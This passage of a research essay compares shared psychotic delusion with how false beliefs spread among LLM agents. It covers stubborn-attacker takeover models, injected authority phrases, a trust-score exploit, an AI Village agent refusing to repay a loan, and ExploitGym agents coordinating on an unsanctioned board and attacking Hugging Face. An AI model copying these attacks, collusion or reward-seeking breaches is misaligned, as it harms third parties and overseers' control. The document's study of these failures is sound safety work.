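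The more serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. Suresh Kumar and colleagues point out that many people with schizophrenia live with relatives who never come to share their delusions. Nobody writes a case report about those relatives, so nobody knows how many of them are isolated too. Let $q$ be the share of isolated pairs among all pairs in which one person has a delusion. If the 42 published cases were typical, 27 isolated and 15 not, isolation would multiply the chance of a shared delusion by

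$$\frac{27/15}{q/(1-q)}$$

The figure of 27 out of 42 doesn't show whether isolation makes sharing a delusion more likely, because that also depends on $q$. If $q$ is 30%, isolation makes sharing about four times as likely. If $q$ is 64%, it makes no difference, and if $q$ is 80%, it cuts the chance by more than half.

A high value of $q$ is plausible because delusions can themselves cause isolation. The mother in Kerala forced her son to stay indoors and cut off contact with the neighbours because she thought they were murderers. The women in Geneva withdrew further as their fear of other people grew. Doctors may also be more likely to recognise the condition in isolated pairs if they learned that isolation is part of it.

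Studies disagree about whether shared delusion is more common in women than in men. Silveira and Seeman found that both were equally affected. In Arnone and colleagues' review, two-thirds of the companions were women, almost exactly the proportion Pronier found among adults in 1892. Arnone and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant, but the test result they report corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which would normally count as significant.

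### What applies to agents

In the classic description, the companion depends on one informant and has no outside check. Both features concern where information comes from, so they can apply to anything that forms conclusions from what others report, including AI agents. The Village agents knew about the list of 93 contacts only through o3, and agents on the simulated web found no page that contradicted the invented claims. Unlike psychiatrists studying a family, researchers can also run the same agents with and without an outside source, or with and without a dominant partner.

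The case of the father in quarantine suggests that one dissenter may not be enough. People repeatedly told the Village agents that the list did not exist, but the agents kept searching for it.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, agents that had only web search made the same mistakes without communicating, which closely resembles simultaneous psychosis. An observer can mistake this for one agent persuading another. Psychiatrists face the same problem with relatives who share genes and a household, but researchers studying agents can replace one of them with a different model and see whether the agreement remains.

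The Geneva daughter's effect on her mother suggests that agreement can make the source of a false belief more certain. Yu and colleagues couldn't measure whether this happens between agents, because the source agent in their experiments with invented facts had a fixed stance.

Plausibility seems to matter less for agents, since the Qwen models accepted most of even the supposedly impossible claims.

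Attachment helps explain shared delusion in people, but this explanation does not carry over to AI agents. Suresh Kumar and colleagues describe a submissive partner who accepts a delusion rather than risk losing a close relationship. In the cases where Arnone and colleagues recorded the length of exposure, companions had lived with the inducer's psychosis for about six years on average. Agents can accept a claim within one round from a participant they have never encountered. Their tendency to agree with others does not depend on a particular bond, so separating agents that have worked together for a long time would not remove it.

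Mental illness has no established counterpart in agents either, although it matters again when the listener is a person using a chatbot. Calling an agent deluded because it believes in a nonexistent wristband would focus attention on the agent, when the fault may lie in the articles it read.

The biggest difference between people and agents is that a person keeps their identity and memories when moved to another ward, while an operator can clear an agent's context, delete its notes and restart it with no trace of the belief. But removing only the source agent may achieve less than separating two people, because its claims remain in documents and in the notes that other agents reread.

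## Dominance: which agents the others follow

The psychiatric reviews only weakly supported the idea that a shared delusion needs a dominant partner, and few case reports describe what the dominance consisted of. Among agents, dominance can mean four things, which researchers can vary separately. An agent may state its claims with more confidence than the others do. Its role, such as manager or reviewer, may give its statements authority. The network may route all messages between the others through it. Or it may refuse to change its mind while the others keep adjusting theirs. In the Village, o3 had several of these advantages. It was in charge of finding a venue, it gave the number of contacts without any sign of doubt, and it kept adding to the list after the others had failed to find it.

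### What happens when agents average their opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of mutual influence in 1974. Each member of a group holds an opinion in the form of a number, such as the probability that a claim is true. In every round, each member replaces its number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers, including its own:

$$b_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

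Here $b_i(t)$ is member $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$. Each member's weights add up to 1.

If all the agents listen to each other, the group doesn't fully adopt any one agent's opinion. For example, if six agents give equal weight to all six opinions, and five start at 0 and one at 1, they all hold 1/6, or about 0.17, after one round.

The result changes completely if the one agent never moves from 1. Suppose the others start at 0 and give it a weight of 0.2 in each round, keeping 0.8 for themselves and each other. Their shared opinion $b$ then follows

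$$b(t+1) = 0.8\,b(t) + 0.2, \qquad b(t) = 1 - 0.8^t$$

After ten rounds the other agents are at about 0.89, and they keep moving towards 1 even though they were right at the start. A lower weight only delays this. With a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, they need about 110 rounds to reach 0.89.

Now let the others also give a weight of 0.2 in each round to a direct measurement that shows 0, which leaves 0.6 for their own opinions:

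$$b(t+1) = 0.6\,b(t) + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0$$

Their opinion stops changing when $b = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5$.

| Round | Opinion without the measurement | Opinion with the measurement |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The measurement keeps the stubborn agent from fully winning over the others, but they still end up halfway between the truth and the error. The measurement would need nine times the stubborn agent's weight to bring them down to 0.1, and it would have to keep its weight in every round. A single check at the start only sets the opening opinion to 0, and the later rounds erase that. This happens to an agent that looks up the capacity of a hall on Monday but has only the group's chat in its context on Tuesday.

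Averaging can go wrong even without a stubborn agent, because agents exchange text rather than numbers. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the opinion an agent was meant to express with the one a reader took from its message. With GPT models, the messages exaggerated opinions in both directions. With Llama, they shifted all opinions downwards, and with Claude, they exaggerated mainly the negative ones. Groups that simply averaged should have ended at 0.50, but the distortions compounded and the groups reached "a confidently wrong consensus". Groups whose members kept some weight on their first opinion stayed much closer to 0.50.

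### One agent that refuses to change its mind

In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model that includes this attachment to a first opinion. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to work out when a single agent can take over a group. In *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem*, the September 2026 announcement of the result by the German science news service idw, Abedini compares the agent to a neighbour who keeps telling everyone that you make noise at night. The agent keeps repeating its claim through the ordinary channels, without hacking the others or changing their instructions.

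In the model, an agent's next opinion has three ingredients:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma\, s_i + (1-\gamma)\Big[\alpha\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

An agent's new opinion is a weighted combination of three parts. The first is $s_i$, the opinion the agent had before the discussion, with weight $\gamma$. The second is its current opinion, whose weight depends on $\alpha$. The third is the opinions of the agents it hears, which get the remaining weight. If $\gamma$ is 0 for every agent, this is DeGroot's model, and one agent that never changes its opinion eventually converts all the others it can reach.

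With $\gamma$ above 0, the others settle somewhere in between. How far they move depends on a quantity that can be called peer pull:

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\alpha}$$

Peer pull is the share of an agent's final opinion that comes from other agents, and the rest comes from its own first opinion. An agent with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ has a peer pull of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. This agent gives its first opinion a tenth of the weight in each round, so that opinion makes up only about 18% of its final one.

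Abedini and colleagues define a takeover as the stubborn agent's opinion making up more than half of the group's final average. They derived the condition for three positions. In a star, one central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which do not hear each other. In a fully connected group, every agent hears all the others. In the table, $N$ is the number of agents and $w$ is the weight that agents who hear the stubborn agent give to its opinion. The last column applies the formulas to six agents that divide their attention equally, so $w$ is 0.2.

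| Position of the stubborn agent | Condition for a takeover | Peer pull needed with six agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hub of a star | $\psi > \frac{N-2}{2(N-1)}$ | 0.40 |
| Fully connected group | $w > \frac{N-2}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\psi}{\psi}$ | 0.77 |
| Leaf of a star | $w > \frac{(N-2)(1-\psi^2)}{2\psi+(N-2)\psi^2}$ | 0.87 |

The agents with a peer pull of 0.82 would give in to a stubborn hub or to a stubborn member of a fully connected group, but not to a stubborn leaf. The hub's condition does not include the weight $w$ because the leaves hear only the hub. For the same reason, adding agents hardly weakens a hub. In a very large group with equal attention, a stubborn leaf or a stubborn member of a fully connected group has almost no influence, while a stubborn hub still determines a share $\psi$ of the outcome.

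The researchers then tested whether real models behave this way. Groups of four, six or eight agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and each agent reported a probability for every option in every round. Half of the 200 questions were about common sense and half were about choosing the right software tool. The researchers gave one agent, the attacker, a random wrong answer as its own belief and told it to keep defending that answer and rebut the others. The attack success rate is the share of the other agents that started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one, on questions that the group answered correctly without an attacker.

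In groups of six, averaged over six models, this rate was 65% with the attacker as the hub, 33% in a fully connected group and 24% with the attacker as a leaf. The equations predict this order. Once fitted, they also reproduced the opinions closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) between 0.85 and 0.98 depending on the model and the questions. When the researchers fitted them only to the rounds through round seven and predicted the last three, $R^2$ was between 0.77 and 0.97. This second result is less impressive than it sounds because opinions in most groups had stopped changing before round ten.

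The choice of model mattered about as much as the attacker's position. In one setting with a highly stubborn and persuasive attacker, the attacker's success rate averaged over positions was 49% for groups of the small model Ministral-3-14B and 9% for groups of GPT-OSS-120B. Prompts that made the honest agents more persuasive lowered this rate most consistently. Making them more stubborn also helped, but mathematically, an honest agent that starts out wrong and won't change its mind distorts the result in the same way as an attacker.

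An attacker instructed to insist is an extreme case, but an honest agent can also become stubborn through its memory, because it rereads the same entry at the start of each session. That entry acts as $s_i$ in the equation, pulling the agent back to its earlier opinion however much the discussion has moved on.

### Errors in central agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied errors that nobody defends. Using six popular programs for building groups of agents, they gave one agent an outdated notice about where to find some data and counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it. When the error started with the first agent in a chain, the hub of a star, or an agent in a shared chat, it reached every agent in five of the six programs and 89% of agents in the sixth. Several of these groups included a reviewer, which did not stop the error.

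In the two star-shaped programs, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error that started in the hub reached 100% of agents, while one that started in an ordinary worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. These groups had four members, so if the rates count all four, an error that never spread beyond the worker would give a rate of 25%. In many runs, then, the error probably didn't appear even in the worker's own output, perhaps because the hub never called on that worker.

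The 100% figure shows how far an error spreads once the hub is committed to it, but gives little evidence of how easily a hub picks one up. Xie and colleagues put the notice in the agent's system-level instructions, which operators use to tell a model how to behave and which models are trained to obey.

Their model treats the error as an infection. In each round, an agent that has not adopted the claim gets one chance to catch it from each neighbour that has:

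$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j}\big(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

In this equation, $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim, $\beta$ is the chance that one neighbour passes it on, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it. The product runs over the agents that $i$ can read. The researchers estimated $\beta$ at 0.37 for a group in which every agent reads every other. One neighbour that has adopted the claim then gives a 37% chance of adoption, and four give $1 - 0.63^4$, or 84%. The estimate used a meaningless codeword, so it measures copying more than belief.

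They derived an early-warning criterion from the model. An error should grow if $\beta\rho > \delta$, where $\rho$, the spectral radius of the network, rises with the number of paths that lead back to where they began. For five agents, $\rho$ is 2 in a star and 4 in a fully connected group, but zero in a one-way chain, because no message ever returns. The criterion therefore fails for chains. It predicts that errors in them never grow, but in the same researchers' tests the error reached 89 to 100% of the agents in chains. The researchers describe the criterion as a rough aid to analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

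Jamshidi combines position with the other sources of influence in one formula. The probability that agent $i$ adopts a claim from agent $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(\beta_1 c_j - \beta_2 D_{ij} + \beta_3 S_{ij}\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Confidence in the claim ($c_j$) and the structural influence of the connection ($S_{ij}$) raise it, and disagreement between the two agents' answers ($D_{ij}$) lowers it. If all three coefficients were 2, with $D$ and $S$ both at 0.5, raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the probability of adoption from 73% to 86%.

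Jamshidi had six agents (two each of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) answer 1,317 questions from two standard tests. With an attacker, the share of false claims grew between the first and last rounds by 18% when the agents formed a ring, by 37% when every agent was connected to every other, and by 45% in a network with a few well-connected agents. Without an attacker, the share fell by 6%, so discussion corrected slightly more errors than it spread.

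The hubs made less difference here than in the experiment by Abedini and colleagues. But Jamshidi compared whole networks rather than positions within a network, and a network of six agents has little room for hubs. Some of the measures are also hard to reconcile. Jamshidi reports that each false claim in the ring caused 0.86 further adoptions. False claims should die out when that number is below 1, but their share grew. The agents may have been making new errors as well as passing on old ones.

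The two experiments also had different results for larger groups. Abedini and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded less often as groups grew from four agents to eight. Jamshidi found that the share of false claims rose from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve. Their models make different assumptions about attention. In an averaging model, the weights an agent gives to opinions add up to 1, so each additional honest neighbour leaves less weight for the stubborn one. In an infection model, an agent can pick up the claim from each additional neighbour, and neighbours that reject the claim don't make that less likely.

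The better assumption probably depends on the task. On a multiple-choice question, support for the right option counts directly against the wrong one. In free text, a false detail can enter an agent's answer without anyone mentioning the correct one. Yu and colleagues found almost no effect of group size, but in their setup the shared web reached every agent regardless of its neighbours.

### Roles, labels and confidence

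An agent's authority can come from a few words in its message. Xie and colleagues inserted one false claim into the agents' messages in three ways and measured how often it ended up in the group's finished work. When the claim was simply stated, it seldom did, although the rate reached 46.7% in one of the 18 combinations of program and task. With phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the rate was 85 to 100% in five of the six programs. With an invented security emergency, it was 77 to 100%. In the sixth program, CrewAI, both versions had rates between 32 and 52%. CrewAI has the same star shape as LangGraph, where nearly every attempt succeeded, so the way a hub handles incoming messages matters as well as its position.

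An attacker can use these phrases without effort, and honest agents use them too. An agent that writes "confirmed" after a superficial check gives its error the same advantage. Kwon found that agents accept a forged "system of record" as readily as a bare assertion, which suggests that such labels don't always add much. But in that test the agents already trusted the memory in which they found the claim.

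Labels have more influence when the operator vouches for them. In one test, Abedini and colleagues attached a trust score to each message, based on how well the sender had answered ten warm-up questions, and told the agents to rank their peers by it. An attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly to earn a high score, then began promoting a wrong answer. It succeeded 95% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 9% for an ordinary attacker in a group without scores. With GPT-5 mini, the rates were 83% and 19%. The scores made GPT-OSS-120B, which had resisted best without them, the most vulnerable model. Because the agents were following instructions, this doesn't show that they defer naturally, but agents in many real groups are also instructed to follow a manager or a lead agent.

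A corrupted checker might do more damage than a corrupted agent, because the agents rely on the checker's approval. Jamshidi's figures seem to support this, but the attacks also differed in volume. The share of false claims grew by 45% when the attacker biased the program that verified claims, by 28% with one corrupted agent, and by 12% with two that worked together. These attacks injected 3,140, 2,720 and 2,185 claims respectively. Since the damage rose with the number of injected claims, the checker's role may have contributed little.

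Of the sources of influence, confidence has the least clear evidence. In Jamshidi's experiment, GPT-5.3 accounted for 35% of the spread of false claims and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 18%. Jamshidi attributes this to overconfidence, because GPT-5.3 was 95% confident and 72% accurate. But DeepSeek was almost as confident (94%) and made about a quarter as many false claims, so GPT-5.3 may have spread more errors simply because it made more. Jamshidi's tables also conflict on whether confidence is a useful signal of accuracy. In one, accuracy rises steadily with confidence, but in another, high-confidence answers are less accurate (76%) than medium-confidence answers (87%).

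A better test would change how an argument sounds without changing its content. *Social Dynamics As Critical Vulnerabilities That Undermine Objective Decision-making In LLM Collectives* (2026) partly does this. One agent makes the final decision for a group, and the researchers separately vary the number of adversaries among its peers, their relative capability, the length of their arguments and the style they use. This helps show whether the others follow an agent because it seems expert or only because it writes more.

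### The loan in the AI Village

In August 2026, a whole group came to see a dispute about money the way one agent with an assigned role had described it. This account comes from floomf2653, the outside viewer whose reconstruction also covers Claude Opus 4.5's confusion about its own messages.

Each agent had its own task in this round. Claude Opus 4.6 traded on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money called mana, and had taken out a loan there. Opus 4.5 wrote a blog, and GLM-5.2 looked after the agents' wellbeing. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the organisers' page about another agent in the Village, partly confirms this setting by reporting that Sol turned down the wellbeing studies and a loan from a Manifold spectator.

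Late in the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 realised that the loan was due the next day and that all its mana was tied up in bets. It had also wrongly believed that the tennis player Jannik Sinner had won two Grand Slam titles. It considered selling its bets on Sinner at a loss, so it evidently still meant to repay the loan. Shortly before 2 p.m., someone broke into its account and sent most of its mana away. Messages about the loan followed, many from people with a financial stake in the repayment.

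GLM-5.2 was watching these messages. At 3:16 p.m. it told Opus 4.6 that a renewed request for payment was instance 58 of "Pattern 14", a category the agents used for attempts to manipulate them. Eight minutes later, it concluded that three parties were running a coordinated "pressure campaign" and warned the whole group to be careful about passing on further demands. At 3:57 p.m., Opus 4.6 edited its memory, replacing an instruction to ignore all spam with "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".

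From then on, the agents treated offers of help as pressure too. Some users sent mana so that Opus 4.6 could repay the loan, and others each paid the 10 mana that Manifold charges for a message. The agents first classified all these payments as part of the campaign. In a later draft for a blog post, they described the same payments as a community restoring the stolen money. At noon on 7 August, Opus 4.6 announced that it would not repay even if someone gave it the full amount.

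The belief in a campaign had also led Opus 4.5 that morning to mistake its own old message for an impostor's. The draft post listed the supposed impersonation as instance 66 of Pattern 14, so the mistake became further evidence of manipulation.

floomf2653 argues that GLM-5.2's warnings led Opus 4.6 to break its promise. The timing fits, but the wording of the memory entry is better evidence, because "pressure" and "campaign" are GLM-5.2's own terms from half an hour earlier. Other causes are also plausible. The break-in had given Opus 4.6 a good reason to distrust messages about its money. It also had a motive of its own, as it explained that paying would "gut my balance and directly contradict my goal".

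GLM-5.2 was also partly right. Someone had taken the mana, and some of the messages were hostile. But it wrongly treated every request for repayment as an attack, including those from people who wanted a borrower to keep its word. An agent assigned to protect other agents may be especially likely to make this mistake. Nobody can tell whether the others believed GLM-5.2 because of its official role or would have believed any agent that gave the same warning as firmly and as often.

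### Rumours among people

Rumours on social media suggest that a false claim can spread widely without a dominant source. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, each about a story that fact-checkers had rated true, false or mixed. A cascade is a post and all the reposts that descend from it. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

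The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average than those who spread true ones, and had been less active and on Twitter for less time, so well-connected accounts did not explain the difference. After allowing for such differences, the researchers estimated that users were 70% more likely to repost a false story than a true one. The false stories contained more that was new to their readers, which the researchers suggested was one reason.

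The false cascades also passed through longer chains of people and were wider at each step, mostly because they were larger. Cascades that reach more people are longer and wider whatever they are about. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. In the terms of Xie and colleagues' model, a falsehood has a higher $\beta$ but spreads through the same kinds of paths as the truth.

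The comparison with agents is limited because a repost doesn't show that someone believes a story, and the data include only stories that fact-checkers chose to examine. People on Twitter also decide what to read and share, whereas an agent in a fixed workflow has to work from whatever the previous agent wrote. Novelty can therefore influence what spreads less than it does on Twitter, and an agent's position in the workflow can influence it more.

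If Juul and Ugander's result also holds for AI agents, an operator who knows only which agents passed a claim on, and in what order, cannot tell a false claim from an equally popular true one.

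## Isolation: when no independent evidence comes in

In many published cases of folie à deux, the two people see few outsiders. A thousand agents in constant conversation can still be isolated if all their evidence traces back to the same source. In the averaging model, a steady outside measurement limited a stubborn agent's influence. A group can lack such a measurement because its members never learn whether they were right, because they all run the same model and make the same mistakes, or because the one member with the decisive fact doesn't mention it.

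### A check that did not exist

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found each other on an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what these agents believed. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the board and about 1,300 agents' transcripts.

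From the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, the agents concluded that the scorer would read the full record of what they had done, not just their final answers, and reject any answer they had not reached through the intended flaw. This was a reasonable inference, because their instructions also told them to use only that flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

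Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. Within hours, the agents on the board had answers that the real scorer would have accepted, but they thought these answers were worthless. About ten hours after one agent started the board, a new agent arrived with the same task. The first agent shared its notes and told the new one that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", the group's term for a scorer that checks how an agent got its answer. It stated this as fact, without mentioning that the claim was an inference from a paper.

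The newcomer became one of the board's main coordinators. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. From the evening of 9 July until the agents turned to attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, most activity on the board was aimed at satisfying or defeating the imagined check.

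The belief also contributed to the attack, in which about 700 agents took part. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and the model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents also had other motives, and 89 of the 100 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

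A second false belief grew out of the first. Agents that had already seen the answer to their task called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find that moment in their records and disqualify them whatever they did later. They warned newcomers not to look. Coordinators also asked poisoned agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, since they supposedly had no score left to lose. One agent hesitated, reasoned that seeing the answer early had made its own run less valuable, and apparently agreed. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments, although they could still have passed.

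### Why the agents dropped their theories about resets

The same agents were much better at correcting another set of false beliefs. The environments they worked in sometimes restarted without warning, and the agents tried to work out why. One early theory was that environments restarted when they ran out of memory. As restarts became more common, many agents reported that their own environments had restarted with hardly any memory in use, and the theory fell out of favour.

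The agents then looked for a timetable. After a wave of restarts on the evening of 9 July, one agent announced when the next wave would come and told a team to prepare for it. The prediction rested on very little evidence and was wrong, as other agents quickly pointed out. Another agent later noticed the interval between two larger waves and expected it to repeat. It persuaded several others to speed up their plans, but the next wave came much later than predicted. Agents eventually built an automatic log that recorded restarts as they happened and could help distinguish between explanations for the restarts.

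Agents held these theories at least as confidently as the belief about the scorer, and acted on them too. The main difference was that they got feedback on these theories. Many agents could see whether a predicted restart happened, and they were still running afterwards and could tell the others. By contrast, OpenAI's system shut an agent down once it had submitted its answer. An agent that submitted one of the supposedly worthless answers would have passed, but it would not have found out and could not have told the others. Some agents may have done this, but METR did not study the final submissions in detail.

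The agents knew that they lacked this information and tried several times to find out how the scoring worked. The most successful attempt that METR traced revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, which showed that a scorer ran but not what it would accept. METR could not determine how the last attempt turned out.

Feedback is probably only part of the explanation. A published paper and the agents' own instructions supported the belief about the scorer, while the theories about restarts were guesses, which an agent should give up more readily. METR also relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and found that these made mistakes. Still, agents dropped the memory theory because specific observations contradicted it, and they could not make such observations about the scorer.

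Adding agents to the group could not solve this problem. Twelve hundred agents observed twelve hundred sets of restarts, but no scores. When several agents separately read the paper and came to the same conclusion, their agreement added little evidence, because about 95% of the agents ran the same internal OpenAI model.

### Many copies of one model

Anthropic found several examples of how alike such copies are. In one experiment, it asked a group of agents to build a computer game together. Of 30 agents that ran the same model and started at the same time, 18 each created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

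A branch name can't be right or wrong, so 18 agents can't have chosen the same one because it was correct. Their agreement has to come from the model, instructions and situation they share. The example is therefore a useful measure of how much agreement a group can produce without any evidence.

Similar agents also make similar mistakes. Anthropic asked another group of agents to work together while each made something impressive. More than half chose to build either a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run the same model.

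He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, measured the harm from such similarity. Groups of 16 agents running the open model gpt-oss-120b searched a grid of 101 by 101 points for the one with the highest payoff, which was always 100. Each agent chose one point in each of 15 rounds and could see the past choices and payoffs of three neighbours. In the first round, when the agents had no information and would have done best to spread out, they chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. A group of 16 therefore usually learned no more from that round than one agent could have learned alone.

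The researchers then added one sentence to the first-round instructions, telling each agent to pick its starting point at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points. It also raised the share of games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 from 25–54% to 62–76%, depending on the difficulty of the grid. The agents were as capable as before, but the group now started with 16 different pieces of evidence.

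The agents still converged quickly. In 86% of their later choices, they picked a point close to one a neighbour had just tried, compared with 54% for people who had played the same kind of game in an earlier study. By the last round, the agents' choices were two or three grid steps apart on average, while people's were about ten steps apart. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69). This link was weaker for the agents with random starts (0.42) and weaker still for those without (0.25). He et al. tested only one model with one set of instructions, so other models may not share its preference for the centre.

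### Four scouts, one of them lying

A group that has several real sources can catch a false report by comparing them. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scouts, which were scripts rather than models, each reported on part of this world. One of them gave false information that affected the decisions, and did so at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

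The scouts' areas partly overlapped, so it was possible to find the liar by comparing reports. If one scout reports that a route is fast and another that it is slow, the listener knows only that one of them is wrong. If a third agrees with the second, the listener can suspect the first and stop trusting it, even about places no other scout has seen. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it.

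As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible performance. This is encouraging for groups with access to several independent sources, but the listener's task was easier than it often is, because three of the four scouts were honest and had seen the world for themselves. If they had repeated what the liar told them, as happens in write-back, the rule of two contradictions would have led the listener to treat whichever scout disagreed as the liar.

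### Facts that nobody mentions

Groups can also make wrong decisions when their members together have all the evidence they need. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a test of this called the hidden profile. Each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The common facts favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling its members' private facts.

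Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents have to choose where people should evacuate to. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is a driveway as well. In addition, each agent knows one of these facts:

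- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. None of the four facts looks decisive alone. The agent that knows about the truck has no particular reason to mention it, and the agents don't know that their information differs.

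Li and colleagues built 65 such tasks and tested 15 models on them, usually in groups of four. Anthropic ran its own version with 400 trials per model. In each trial, four agents chose between two options in a decision such as hiring or buying property. The table compares the groups with single agents that had all the facts.

| Who decided | Right before discussion (%) | Right after discussion (%) | Right when given all the facts (%) |
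| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| People, three of Li and colleagues' tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| Average of 15 models, all 65 tasks | 8–22 | 30.1 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's tasks | – | about 85 | near 100 |
| Other models, Anthropic's tasks | – | 17–36 | near 100 |

The low figures in the last row are close to chance. Anthropic counted a group as right only if at least three of its four members voted for the better option. If each member had flipped a coin, that would have happened 31% of the time. Most of these groups therefore got little or no benefit from information that would have let any one member choose correctly almost every time.

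People fail in a similar way. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups talk much more about facts everyone knows than about facts only one person knows. More people can bring up a shared fact, and each mention makes it seem more important.

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to use them. On 18 of the tasks, they made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Gemini's starting accuracy was much higher on the full set of tasks, at 55%, so the size of its gain is uncertain, but both models could clearly use the facts once they had them. Adding a secretary that summarised the discussion in each round helped much less, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 24.1%, because the summaries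 couldn't include facts that no agent had mentioned.

Asking agents to share more solved only part of the problem. On the three tasks in the table, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Longer discussion didn't reliably raise accuracy, which was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20, though with so few tasks the final drop could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most successful models, remarked when a fact was new to it and asked the others what else they knew, while weaker models agreed on a town before the private facts came up.

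Discussion generally helped larger groups less. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven. Groups of six gained more than groups of five, however, and most group sizes had only five to seven tasks. Still, the overall decline makes sense, because each member of a larger group has a smaller share of the decisive evidence and hears more agreement before speaking.

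Adding a dissenter can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. The Flash agents had shared their facts well without a dissenter, and the opposition apparently disrupted this.

In the scout test, an agent that believes every report will follow the lying scout. In the hidden-profile test, an agent that dismisses any report the others don't support will ignore the only member that knows about the dam. Anthropic therefore argues that making a model generally more sceptical or more trusting would improve one result and worsen the other. Human institutions make trust depend on circumstances. For example, courts discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Mythos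 5 did well on both tests, so a model can improve at both, probably by judging each report better rather than by trusting all reports more or less.

### When more communication makes a group settle too early

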